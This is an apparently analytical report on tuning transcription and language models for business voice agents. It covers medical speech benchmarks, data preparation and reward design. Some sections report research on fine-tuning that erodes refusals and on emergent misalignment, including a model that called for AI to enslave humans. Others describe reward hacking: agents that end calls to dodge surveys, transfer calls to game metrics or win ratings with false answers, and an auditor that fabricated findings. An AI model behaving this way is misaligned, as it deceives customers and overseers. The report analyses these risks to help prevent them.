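Here *S* is the number of words the model replaced with a wrong one, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words spoken. The result can exceed 100% if the model adds enough words.

Suppose a doctor dictates, "Start the patient on cycloserine two hundred fifty milligrams twice daily." If the model writes "cyclosporine" and gets the other 10 words right, the error rate is 1/11, or 9.1%. The rate would be the same if the model had only left out "the", even though that omission wouldn't change the meaning. If only drug names are counted, the error rate is 100% for the first transcript and 0% for the second.

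Formatting can also distort the error rate. If the model writes "250 mg" for "two hundred fifty milligrams", a literal comparison counts two wrong words and two missing ones, an error rate of 36% for a correct transcript. Researchers therefore convert both texts to a common format before comparing them. But Omi, which makes medical note-taking software, found two bugs in a widely used conversion tool that had been inflating error rates by 2–3%.

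Omi's *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue* tested 42 models on 55 simulated consultations in British English, about 80,500 words in all. It measured each model's word error rate overall, on a list of 179 medical terms, and on drug names.

| Model | All words | Medical terms | Drug names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8.35% | 2.65% | 3.1% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 9.72% | 3.86% | 4.3% |
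| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 9.05% | 4.53% | 9.7% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet 0.6B v3 | 9.35% | 7.25% | 22.0% |
| Google MedASR | 64.38% | 49.66% | 58.0% |

Parakeet has a slightly lower word error rate than Scribe v2 across all words, but its error rate on drug names is five times as high, so a clinic that chose by the ordinary word error rate would pick the more dangerous model.

The table also shows that a medical model can make more drug-name errors than a general one. Scribe v2 and Gemini, both general models, each made fewer than half as many as Deepgram's medical model. MedASR, another medical model, did far worse because it is designed for a single doctor dictating, and Omi tested it on conversations. Agents also have conversations, often over the phone, so a business should check what kind of speech an industry model was trained on as well as what vocabulary it covers.

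Real recordings are harder than simulated ones. *MedTerm-90* (2026), by Appen, a company that sells training data, tested seven services on 1,413 recordings of real physicians dictating notes. The recordings total 90.5 hours, and 70% of them came from telephone dictation lines. Appen measured how many of 30,017 clinical details, such as drugs, diagnoses and blood pressure readings, the transcripts preserved in any written form a clinician would use. Scribe v2 came first with 83.35%, so even the best service lost about one detail in six.

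Amazon's medical model came sixth of the seven with 76.70%, but it had the best score on medications, 83.0%. Its training may have helped with drug names more than with the rest of what doctors say. Appen gave none of the models a list of terms, so the results don't show how much a list would have improved the general models. Appen also ran the test before Scribe v3 came out.

Appen's reviewers then graded 6,425 near-misses by the harm they could cause, and rated 191 as potentially fatal. All seven services transcribed hyponatremia (too little sodium in the blood) as "hypernatremia" (too much). Only Scribe v2 transcribed Zoloft, an antidepressant, as zolpidem, a sleeping pill. Both transcripts would look normal to someone who hadn't heard the recording. A hospital's list of terms would probably include both conditions and both drugs, so a simple list cannot be relied on to fix such errors.

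Results from different tests are not comparable. Corti (2026), which sells clinical speech models, reported an error rate on English medical terms of 1.4% for its own model and 18.1% for ElevenLabs. In Omi's test, ElevenLabs' rate was 3.86%. The companies used different audio and terms, and Corti had an interest in choosing a test that favored its model. Deepgram's *Speech-to-text, tuned for medicine* advertises a word error rate 9.7% lower than that of Scribe v2 Medical on recordings. This advantage is small, Deepgram measured it with its own test, and ElevenLabs is already replacing Scribe v2 Medical.

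### What training adds

Comparing a vendor's medical model with its own general one gives a better idea of what training contributes, since the two presumably have a lot in common. Deepgram (2025) found that its medical model for live speech made 11% fewer errors on all words than its general model did, and recognized 2.7 times as many keywords. Nearly all the benefit must therefore have been in the specialist vocabulary. Since no model can recognize more than 100% of the keywords, the general model recognized at most 37%, which means the test was difficult for it.

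Omi fine-tuned Parakeet 0.6B v2, a small open-weight model with about 600 million weights, on roughly 127 hours of medical speech. According to AI-RADAR's *On-Device Medical ASR*, 71% of this audio was real and 29% was synthetic. Omi then tested the model on 1,513 clips, totaling 7.18 hours, that it had kept out of the training data. Omi's founder reported in *I fine-tuned Parakeet 0.6B for medical ASR* that the error rate on medical terms fell from 8.36% before fine-tuning to 2.37% after.

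That is a 72% reduction, achieved with an amount of audio that many businesses could collect. The bank's 3,000 calls total 250 hours, about twice as much, but they lack corrected transcripts. Drug names remained the weakest area, with an error rate of 4.75%. The starting model was weak, though. A business that begins with a stronger one, such as Scribe, has fewer errors to remove, so it should not expect a reduction of six percentage points.

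Synthetic audio may be important for rare words. If a fund's name comes up in one call in 1,000, the bank's recordings contain it about three times, too few for a model to learn it reliably. Engineers can write sentences that contain the name and have a text-to-speech model read them in many voices. ElevenLabs is well placed to do this because it sells such models, but it has not said that it will. The text-to-speech model must, however, pronounce the name the way customers do. If it mispronounces a Scottish place name, the speech-to-text model will learn the wrong sound.

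Training on specialist speech can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at transcribing ordinary speech. Deepgram's *Nova-3 Medical Batch Model Upgrade* reports that a later version of its medical model for recordings recognized 97.20% of medical keywords, with no observed loss on common or conversational terms. The model card *Omi Med STT v1* gives an overall word error rate of 8.30% for Omi's model after training. That rate was measured on clinical speech, so it doesn't indicate whether the model became worse at transcribing everyday conversation.

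The usual precaution is to include recordings of ordinary speech in the training data. A business should also test the tuned model on both ordinary and specialist calls. This is essential for a voice agent, because most of what callers say is ordinary. Suppose 5% of the words in a clinic's calls are medical, and training lowers the error rate on those from 8% to 3% but raises it on the rest from 5% to 6%. The overall rate then rises from 5.15% to 5.85%. The clinic might still accept this if the extra mistakes were harmless, but not if they affected names, dates or phone numbers.

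The Omi figures and Deepgram's comparison with its general model both measure a fine-tuned model against one without fine-tuning. A business deciding whether to pay for fine-tuning needs a stricter comparison, against the best available model with a good list of terms. A list is quicker to update, but it contains only text, so the model cannot learn from it how callers with a particular accent say their account numbers or what a conversation sounds like on a noisy factory floor. It also does little to help the model distinguish two similar names that are both in use.

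### When a company's own model would pay for itself

Preparing the data is likely to be much of the cost of fine-tuning a speech-to-text model. Somebody has to correct the transcripts, because a model trained on its own mistakes will tend to repeat them. If correcting an hour of audio takes four hours, 90 hours of recordings, about as much real speech as Omi used, would take 360 hours of work. At $40 an hour, that would cost $14,400 before ElevenLabs' fee.

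Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how many errors it removes and what each one costs. For example, a chain of clinics might have an agent that handles 20,000 calls a month with three important terms in each, or 60,000 terms in total. If an industry model with a list of terms gets 4% of them wrong and a fine-tuned model would get 2% wrong, fine-tuning prevents 1,200 errors a month. If correcting each error takes an average of $2 of staff time, the chain saves $2,400 a month and recovers the cost of the transcripts in six months. A chain with a tenth as many calls would take five years to recover the same cost.

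Five years is much longer than a speech-to-text model stays current. Scribe v2 Realtime had a successor after about a year. The chain could reuse its corrected transcripts to train the new version, but each new general model may remove some of the errors that justified the training. For the smaller chain, waiting for the next Scribe could easily be cheaper than tuning the current one.

It makes sense to try the cheaper options first. A business can take a few hundred recorded calls, correct the important terms in their transcripts, and run the calls through the general model and any suitable industry model, with and without a list of terms. The remaining errors will show whether fine-tuning is likely to help. If most of them are new product names, the list needs updating. If they cluster around an accent, a type of phone line or a few pairs of similar words, and the business handles enough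 calls to make them expensive, there is a good case for fine-tuning.

An error costs much more in some calls than in others. Two dollars may cover a misspelled street, but not a prescription for the wrong drug. Fine-tuning is therefore worth more to a clinic, but an error rate of 2% would still leave 1,200 wrong terms a month among the chain's 60,000. Whichever model produced the transcript, the agent should read the name and dose back to the caller or compare them with the patient's records. These checks cost little and would catch many of the errors that fine-tuning might otherwise have prevented, reducing the savings from fine-tuning.

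## Fine-tuning the language model behind an agent

A voice agent can transcribe a caller perfectly and still promise a refund the company doesn't allow, or book an engineer for the wrong date. These mistakes come from the language model, and ElevenLabs plans to help businesses reduce them by fine-tuning open-weight models, whose weights it can change. Such models can also be cheap and fast, and a small one trained for a single job may do it as well as a frontier model that costs several times as much.

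### Open-weight models in ElevenAgents

ElevenLabs already runs five open-weight models on its own infrastructure, so the models' original developers never receive the agents' conversations. *Models*, the documentation page on choosing an agent's language model, lists two Qwen models (Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), GLM 5.2, DeepSeek Flash 4.1 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, alongside 43 closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. ElevenLabs hasn't named the models it will tune, but the five open-weight models are the most likely candidates because it already has the weights and the servers to run them.

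The names of the two Qwen models indicate their size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion of them for each token, a piece of text about four characters long. The larger Qwen has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion per token. Computing time depends mostly on the number of weights used, so the smaller model is the more natural choice for a phone agent.

ElevenLabs said it began hosting language models for speed and cost. Rothwell wrote in *ElevenLabs-hosted LLMs now available in Agents Platform* that GLM 4.5 Air cost roughly a third as much as the alternatives and that Qwen3-30b-a3b produced its first sentence in under 150 milliseconds. Neither model is on the current list, so a business that pays for tuning should ask how long ElevenLabs will keep running the base model.

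A faster language model may not make the whole agent much faster. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, with an untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the researchers' own hardware. The median wait for the language model's first token fell from 457 to 337 milliseconds, but the estimated median wait for speech fell only from 958 to 947. The published averages suggest the Qwen test had as few as five requests, so the exact difference is unreliable. Still, the speech models accounted for more than half of the wait in both cases, and tuning the language model would not shorten that part.

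Customers can already connect their own language model. According to ElevenLabs' *Integrate your own model*, the customer runs the model on a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and the agent sends each turn there. For the agent to use built-in tools, such as transferring or ending a call, the model must support function calling, which means producing structured commands for other software. If the server is slow, ElevenLabs suggests starting the reply with a phrase like "Let me think about that..." to fill the silence.

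A company with good engineers could download an open-weight model today, fine-tune it and use it in its ElevenLabs agent. ElevenLabs' announced service would add help from its researchers and, presumably, hosting alongside the speech models. Neither option suits agents that use one of ElevenLabs' Realtime models, which replace the separately chosen language model.

### Other ways to change an agent's behaviour

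According to ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine*, the request that ElevenAgents assembles for the language model on every turn contains the agent's instructions, the conversation so far, relevant passages from the company's documents, and a description of each tool the agent can use. A business that edits its instructions, documents or tool descriptions changes the model's input, whereas Interaction Engine will choose which model to use.

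| Method | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text sent to the model on every turn | On sale |
| Retrieval | Passages from company documents, added when relevant | On sale |
| Memory | Stored facts about a returning customer | Announced |
| Interaction Engine | Which model handles each part of a conversation | Announced |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Announced |

Instructions are the quickest to change, and the effect can be large. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that decides which caregivers a home-care agency should contact about a vacant shift. An early version approved only 2 of 49 candidates because it treated mild preferences as reasons for rejection. After Wang changed one line of the prompt, it approved 40. Finding and fixing the same fault by fine-tuning would have taken days or weeks.

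Suppose the phone company lowers the largest refund its agent may give from £100 to £50. It should put the new limit in the agent's instructions or in a document the agent retrieves. It should also program the refund tool to reject anything higher, since a persuasive caller might talk the model into an exception. Fine-tuning on last year's calls could teach the model the old limit, because staff in those calls offered up to £100. If the company does tune the model, it can state a different limit in each training example's instructions, so that the model learns to use the limit it is given.

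Giving the agent the company's tone of voice is a better reason to tune. The company might want short, plain sentences that sound natural when spoken, and prompting for this tends to work only some of the time. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters and two small OpenAI models to answer conversationally. Even with only 100 training examples, tuning produced the desired style more often than instructions did, without making the content of the answers worse. But the examples came from Wikipedia articles rather than real calls, and a frontier model might follow instructions well enough without training.

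A caller's preferred language is a fact about one person, so it belongs in Memory. Murphy writes that Memory will recognize returning customers once they have verified their identity, and will store details that the company's main customer database has no field for. Businesses can already give an agent stored facts through an outside service, as Mem0's *ElevenLabs* explains. For first-time callers, ElevenAgents has a tool that switches language when the caller does. Fine-tuning would help only if the model performed poorly in the language.

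Getting an agent to use a booking tool reliably may take several methods. In one example call from *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language models inside voice agents, the model chooses the right tool to reschedule a delivery but still makes four mistakes. A model can, for instance, pick the wrong date or act before the caller has agreed. ElevenLabs advises using the tool's definition to describe what it does and the agent's instructions to explain when to use it. It also warns that each extra tool lengthens the prompt and makes it harder for the model to call the right ones in order, so removing unused tools may help. If mistakes persist, the company running the agent could have Interaction Engine send bookings to a stronger model, or fine-tune a cheaper one on many examples of correct bookings.

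### Turning calls into training data

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to fine-tune a language model, trains the model to reproduce example replies. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether it will use this method, but it is a common first step and suits a business that has recorded many good conversations.

The company first selects its calls. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju, 2026) started with 301,822 synthetic banking conversations and kept those with between 5 and 100 turns, about 200,000. Shorter conversations often ended before the problem was clear, and longer ones tended to be repetitive. A business with real calls can also select for quality. The phone company might keep only calls in which the agent solved the problem and the customer didn't call back within a week. It should still include some in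 which the right outcome was a refusal or a transfer to a person, or the tuned model may learn to agree to requests too often.

The next step is to remove personal data, because a language model can memorize details from training examples and repeat them to someone else. Replacing names and addresses with placeholders may teach the model to say the placeholders aloud. It is better to replace each detail with an invented one and use it consistently throughout the call, so that the address the caller gives still matches the one the agent enters in the booking tool. Whether the company may use the calls at all is a separate question of consent and contract.

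Somebody then has to correct the bad replies. If the phone company's current agent promises engineer visits that don't exist, a model trained on its raw transcripts will learn to promise them too. Cooray and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the agents' answers to be clearer and more natural, then used an automatic filter to remove offensive content. A business could do the same with a frontier model, but people who know its rules should check a sample, because a fluent rewrite can add a false promise as easily as remove one.

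The caller's side should stay as the speech-to-text model produced it, apart from the personal details. Training data for Scribe, by contrast, needs correct transcripts. On live calls the language model will receive misheard words, and *MTVA-Bench* notes that the software that detects when a caller has finished speaking sometimes splits one sentence into two or three messages. A model trained only on tidy text will be less prepared for these errors.

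Each example also needs everything else the model would have received at that moment, including instructions, retrieved documents and tool results. Suppose an employee looked up a bill on screen and said, "You owe £42." If the training example leaves out the lookup, the model learns to state a balance without checking. Wang avoided this by rebuilding each recorded request exactly as the live system would have sent it. *Call2Instruct* (2026) describes software that turned more than 3,000 recorded telecoms calls into questions and answers for fine-tuning. The conversion can therefore be automated, but the researchers tested the resulting model only on some simulated requests.

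Training then raises the probability of the agent's words. For an agent's reply with *n* tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where *yₜ* is the token at position *t*, *c* is everything that came before the reply, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.2 when the agent really said "Friday", that token adds 1.61 to the sum. At a probability of 0.8 it adds only 0.22. Engineers usually leave the caller's words out of the sum, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to produce them. Otherwise it would also practise complaining about its broadband.

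Fine-tuning can require little computation. Cooray and colleagues trained adapters for nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each model took 5 to 14 hours on a single GPU for three passes through the data. They kept each example to 512 tokens by summarizing the earlier conversation. A working agent's instructions and documents can be far longer, which slows training, and Wang allowed up to 65,536 tokens.

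Finally, the company tests the model on calls it didn't use for training. Cooray and colleagues used 70% of their examples for training, 10% to monitor progress and 20% for the final test. All of a customer's calls should go into the same group, because otherwise the model may do well by memorizing a case. Reserving the most recent calls for testing also makes sense, since they are closest to the ones the agent will handle next.

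Recorded calls can test only one reply at a time, because if the tuned model asks a question the original agent didn't ask, the recording contains no answer. For a complete conversation, a second language model can play the caller. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a mock database to check both what the agent said and whether it changed the right record.

### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

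The most detailed recent comparison of accuracy, speed and cost comes from Wang's home-care agent. The live system ran on GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation, with long instructions. Wang fine-tuned the open-weight Qwen3-8B on 11,621 of the system's recorded decisions and tested it on 880 others. When Wang re-ran a sample of the original prompts, GPT-5.4-nano gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time, so agreement with its old decisions is a poor measure of quality. The accuracy and error rates below instead come from a professional scheduler who judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made each decision.

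| | GPT-5.4-nano, prompted | Qwen3-8B, untuned | Qwen3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 70.5% | 88.8% |
| Unsuitable caregivers approved | 19.9% | – | 27.3% |
| Suitable caregivers rejected | 9.8% | – | 2.4% |
| Malformed outputs | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Median response time | 7.1 s | 14.9 s | 2.9 s |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions | $1.90–$7.70 | – | $0.19–$0.38 |

Tuning clearly made Qwen usable, but it was only slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4-nano and approved more unsuitable people. Those extra approvals might be acceptable when the next step is only a message asking about a shift, but for an agent that approves refunds they would outweigh the small gain in accuracy. Size also mattered, as a tuned model with 4 billion weights still produced malformed outputs 12% of the time.

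The low cost depends on the graphics processor always being busy, but few companies receive calls evenly through the day and night. At a tenth of full load, 1,000 decisions would cost $1.90 to $3.80, ten times as much, and most of the saving would disappear. ElevenLabs could use adapters to spread the cost over many customers. Wang's agent hadn't gone live with the tuned model, and even 2.9 seconds is too slow for ordinary turns in a phone call.

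Using tools across a whole conversation is harder than making one yes-or-no decision. Chen and colleagues at Salesforce fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which is from the same family as one of the models ElevenLabs hosts, using reinforcement learning on public and synthetic data. Its success rate on 97 simulated business tasks rose from 79% to 87%. GPT-4.1 scored 82%, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both scored 91%.

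Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 74% to 91% in field service, which covers engineers' visits, but left it at 77% in customer service, where GPT-5.5 scored 92%. For a phone company's agent, switching to a better general model could have done more than this tuning. Chen and colleagues' result is also less favourable than Wang's on cost, because their model has 120 billion weights and needs much more hardware than Wang's, which has 8 billion.

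Results also depend on how researchers score the replies. Cooray and colleagues measured how closely each model's wording matched the reference answers. A tuned Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 0.396 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.304. But human judges, who rated the replies from 1 to 5, preferred GPT-4.1 by 4.63 to 4.07. Tuning had taught the small model the expected phrasing, but its replies were less useful. The small model the judges rated highest, a Llama with 3 billion weights, scored 4.15, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at 4.19. A tuned Gemma model of similar size scored 2.69, so the choice of starting model matters a great deal.

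Some of the other wins for small models are against weak models. *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), from Amazon Web Services, reports a 77.55% pass rate on a tool-use test for a tuned model with 350 million weights, against 26% for an early version of ChatGPT. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), another small model beat GPT-4.1 on airline bookings after reinforcement learning, but GPT-4.1 is several generations old, and businesses on ElevenAgents can now choose GPT-6 Astra instead.

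Fin, a customer-service company formerly called Intercom, has tried tuning on a much larger scale. Its first Apex model, built on an undisclosed open-weight model, resolved 73.1% of customers' issues at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5.4, which resolved 71.1%, according to Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*. One large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. Fin also reports that a later model for multi-step problems achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5. All these figures come from Fin, which sells the models.

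On the phone, Fin Voice 2 resolved 24.5% more issues than Fin Voice 1 and responded 0.43 seconds faster, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*. These are two versions of a product, so tuning may not account for the whole improvement. Fin also has data that an ordinary business lacks. VentureBeat reported that Fin was resolving 2 million queries a week when it launched Apex, and its training data come from many companies. A single business could learn its own customers' habits from its calls, but it would have far fewer examples of unusual problems.

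Fin's earlier progress is a reason to consider improving parts of an agent other than its main language model. Fergal Reid, Fin's chief AI officer, explained on the podcast Chain of Thought that its resolution rate rose from 30% to nearly 70%, mostly because of better systems for finding and ranking information. Fin had also been spending $250,000 a month on GPT to summarize conversations, and saved almost all of that by switching to a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Summarizing is narrow, frequent and easy to check, which makes it a safer first project than replacing the model that talks to customers.

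### Harmless data and weaker safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can partly undo that training even when nobody intends it. When Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on a general set of harmless instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes similar damage to the same model after training on school mathematics problems. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness in models that take sound as input.

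One explanation, from research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and a small part of the network. A refusal often starts with an apology. If the phone company trains its model on thousands of replies that start with "Of course, I can help with that", the model may become more likely to start that way when it should refuse. Filters for toxic text would not flag those replies. Formatting may matter too, since one study found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most harm. Phone calls contain few of these, so transcripts may be somewhat safer to train on than written support articles.

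A rarer problem is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, including calls for AI to enslave humans. A business wouldn't train on such code, but its transcripts might include staff who mislead customers about fees or make it hard to cancel. No experiment described here tested whether sales calls have the same effect, but the possibility is a good reason to remove those transcripts.

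Later work suggests the effect is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights and from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models that found a rate well below 1%, though still about ten times the rate before tuning. ElevenLabs hosts a DeepSeek model and a Qwen with 397 billion weights. These are newer than many of the models tested and may behave differently, but the smaller Qwen looks like the safer choice.

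The best-supported remedy is to stop training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping once they had learned the task prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Where researchers couldn't inspect the model during training, reducing the size of each training step removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

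Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the training schedule and found no strong version that was better aligned and fit the training data equally well. The two results are compatible because stopping early gives a slightly worse fit. A business that asks for the highest possible score on its chosen metric may be asking for the extra training that causes misalignment.

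Misalignment seems harder to repair after fine-tuning than to prevent. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data lowered a misaligned model's misalignment score from 95 to 55 in one example, but its answer still contained stereotypes. It is better to screen the data beforehand and save copies of the model at several points during training, so that engineers can return to an earlier one.

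The phone company should run the same safety test before and after tuning, with requests suited to its business. Callers are more likely to ask for another customer's address than for instructions to make a weapon. The test also has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a model fails on 0.5% of these requests, a test with 100 requests has a 61% chance of finding no failures. With 600, the chance falls to 5%.

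ElevenAgents has some protection that fine-tuning can't weaken, because it runs outside the language model. Separate software checks messages for content such as harassment, violence and self-harm, and ends the conversation if it finds any. It might not catch a polite disclosure of somebody's address or an unjustified refund. To prevent those, the company needs limits in the agent's tools, such as a customer database that releases a record only after the caller has passed an identity check.

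## Training an agent on a business metric

Staniszewski compares the planned service to a company's own reinforcement-learning stack, which implies more than one round of training. Murphy adds that a business will be able to "continuously optimize based on each new interaction", so ElevenLabs apparently intends repeated updates. It hasn't explained how they would work, but most reinforcement learning on language models follows roughly the same pattern.

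Reinforcement learning suits a business that can tell whether a call went well but can't write down the ideal reply. The choice of score is very important, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the business doesn't want.

### From scored calls to a new model

The phone company would first log each call, including the transcript, the tools the agent used, and later events such as a second call about the same problem. It would then score each call using the customer's rating, an automatic check, or both. Engineers would use these scores as rewards to train the language model, then test the new version and deploy it. Its calls would provide the data for the next round of training.

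In a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same request, and the software compares each reply's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − m) / d

Here *r* is the reply's reward, *m* is the group's average and *d* is its standard deviation. If four replies to a complaint about a late engineer score 5, 3, 3 and 1, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The best reply has an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41. Training therefore makes the best more likely and the worst less likely, while the middle two have little effect. If all four replies score the same, the model learns nothing from that request.

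A real call contains only one reply to each request, so the company has to decide where to get the other replies and scores. Logged calls cost little and expose no customer to an untested agent, but they show only how customers reacted to the old agent. If that agent never offered Saturday appointments, the company can't tell from the logs whether callers would have welcomed one.

With simulated callers, the agent can try eight answers to the same complaint, and its mistakes harm nobody. But another language model plays the caller and guesses the rating, so training may produce an agent that gets high ratings from the simulator but annoys people. The company could make the guesses more realistic by training a separate model on its logged calls to predict what a customer would have said.

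Live trials measure how customers react to new behaviour, but they expose those customers to the agent's errors. They are also slow. If the reward depends on whether a customer calls back within a week, the company has to wait a week for each score. It would be sensible to train the agent on logs first, then on simulated callers, and then check the result in a small live trial. Murphy mentions only data from live deployments, which could mean logs, live trials or both.

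### Preference training

Preference training is a simpler way to use customers' or reviewers' judgements. Someone compares two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and the model trains on a fixed file of these pairs. The engineers don't have to generate and score new replies during training. In the common version called direct preference optimization, the loss for one pair is

L = −ln σ(β[ln(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − ln(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

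where *y₊* is the better reply, *y₋* is the worse one, *p* is the probability under the model in training, and *p₀* is the probability under the original. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss discourages large departures from the original model. At the start *p* equals *p₀*, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the better reply twice as likely and the worse one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

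Callers rarely hear two versions of a reply, so a phone company would have to pay reviewers to compare them. It could instead use Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeated KTO over several rounds, each time with feedback on the latest version of the model. Repeating preference training this way makes it much like reinforcement learning, and just as dependent on good feedback.

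Comparing two replies can be safer than scoring each one separately. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden faults. When they scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target was more robust. Customer service is a very different task, but a reviewer who rates calls one at a time could similarly miss a confident false statement that would stand out beside an accurate reply.

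### Customer satisfaction as a reward

A CSAT rating comes directly from the customer, so the bank doesn't have to define what makes a call good. But few customers leave a rating. If 10% of callers answer the survey, the bank's 3,000 recorded calls yield about 300 ratings. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the bank would need about 2,260 ratings for each of two agents, or about 45,000 calls in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference between them.

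Customers who answer a satisfaction survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose 800 of 1,000 callers are satisfied, and 5% of them respond, compared with 20% of the 200 dissatisfied callers. The company receives 40 good ratings and 40 bad ones, although 80% of callers were satisfied. An agent could raise its average rating by ending difficult calls before it offers the survey.

One rating also has to cover the whole call. An agent might quote the wrong balance in its third reply and arrange a convenient appointment in its tenth. If the customer gives 5 out of 5, simple training methods reinforce both replies. Across many thousands of calls, wrong balances should coincide with lower ratings and this mistaken reinforcement should mostly average out, but only if customers notice the errors.

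Customers often can't spot a false answer before they rate the agent. A customer who is told there is no cancellation fee may give the agent full marks and discover the £60 charge three weeks later. A second survey after the next bill would catch some of these cases, but it would delay the reward by a month and probably get even fewer answers.

### Reliability as a reward

Once the business has defined reliability, software can check it on every call, which avoids some of these problems. Murphy names the metric without defining it. For bookings, the phone company might require the database to contain exactly one appointment after the call, with the date and address the caller confirmed. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes similar work at Microsoft, where reinforcement learning used "terminal-state rewards", which depend on the state of things when the agent finishes its task.

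Such a check ignores how the agent reached the result. An agent would pass even if it was rude or read out another customer's address before making the right booking. An agent could also keep a perfect record by transferring every difficult call to a person, so the definition should count unnecessary transfers as failures. The company must also decide whether it cares about average success or consistency. If an agent gets a booking right 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding in all of eight independent attempts is only 43%.

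Answers to questions about prices or rules are harder to check because they aren't recorded in a database. Employees also make mistakes, so comparing the agent's answers with theirs is unreliable. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) therefore uses rewards for the individual claims in a reply. Its agent, trained from Qwen3.6-27B, answers questions about referral programmes.

The rate of invented facts this check measured depended on which model acted as judge and on the instructions it was given. The judge examined the agent's answers but not the assumptions in its questions. At a phone company, it would miss an agent asking "Which of your two lines is faulty?" when the customer has only one. The referral agent only looked up information, so its results don't show how well such rewards would work for an agent that can issue refunds or change a contract.

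### How the weights in a reward decide the outcome

Most businesses will want satisfied customers and an agent that follows the rules. Suppose the phone company is choosing between two agents. Agent A has an average CSAT of 4.6 out of 5 and breaks company policy in 8% of calls, for example by giving refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. Agent B scores 4.1 and breaks policy in 1% of calls. The company combines the two measures as

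R = CSAT − k × violation rate

where *k* is the penalty for a violation. Agent A has the higher reward if

4.6 − 0.08k > 4.1 − 0.01k

which simplifies to k < 0.5/0.07, or about 7.1.

| *k* | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 4.10 | A |
| 5 | 4.20 | 4.05 | A |
| 10 | 3.80 | 4.00 | B |
| 25 | 2.60 | 3.85 | B |

Every row uses the same data about the agents, so only the company's choice of *k* changes the winner. The company can set *k* by dividing the cost of a violation by the value of an extra point of satisfaction. If an extra point is worth £2 per call and a violation costs £10, *k* is 5 and agent A wins. If a violation costs £50, *k* is 25 and agent B wins comfortably. An ElevenLabs researcher can explain this calculation, but the customer has to supply the figures because only it knows what a wrongly promised refund costs.

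The accuracy of the violation check also matters. If it catches only half of each agent's violations, the measured rates are 4% and 0.5%, and *k* has to exceed 14.3 for agent B to score higher. A company that set *k* at 10 to get the careful agent's behaviour would get agent A's instead.

Training scores individual calls, so it can do more than pick between two finished agents. On a scale from 1 to 5, agent A's violations can have raised its average by at most 0.32 points, and only if every customer on those calls gave 5 instead of 1. At least 0.18 points of its lead over agent B must therefore come from its other calls, perhaps because its manner is warmer.

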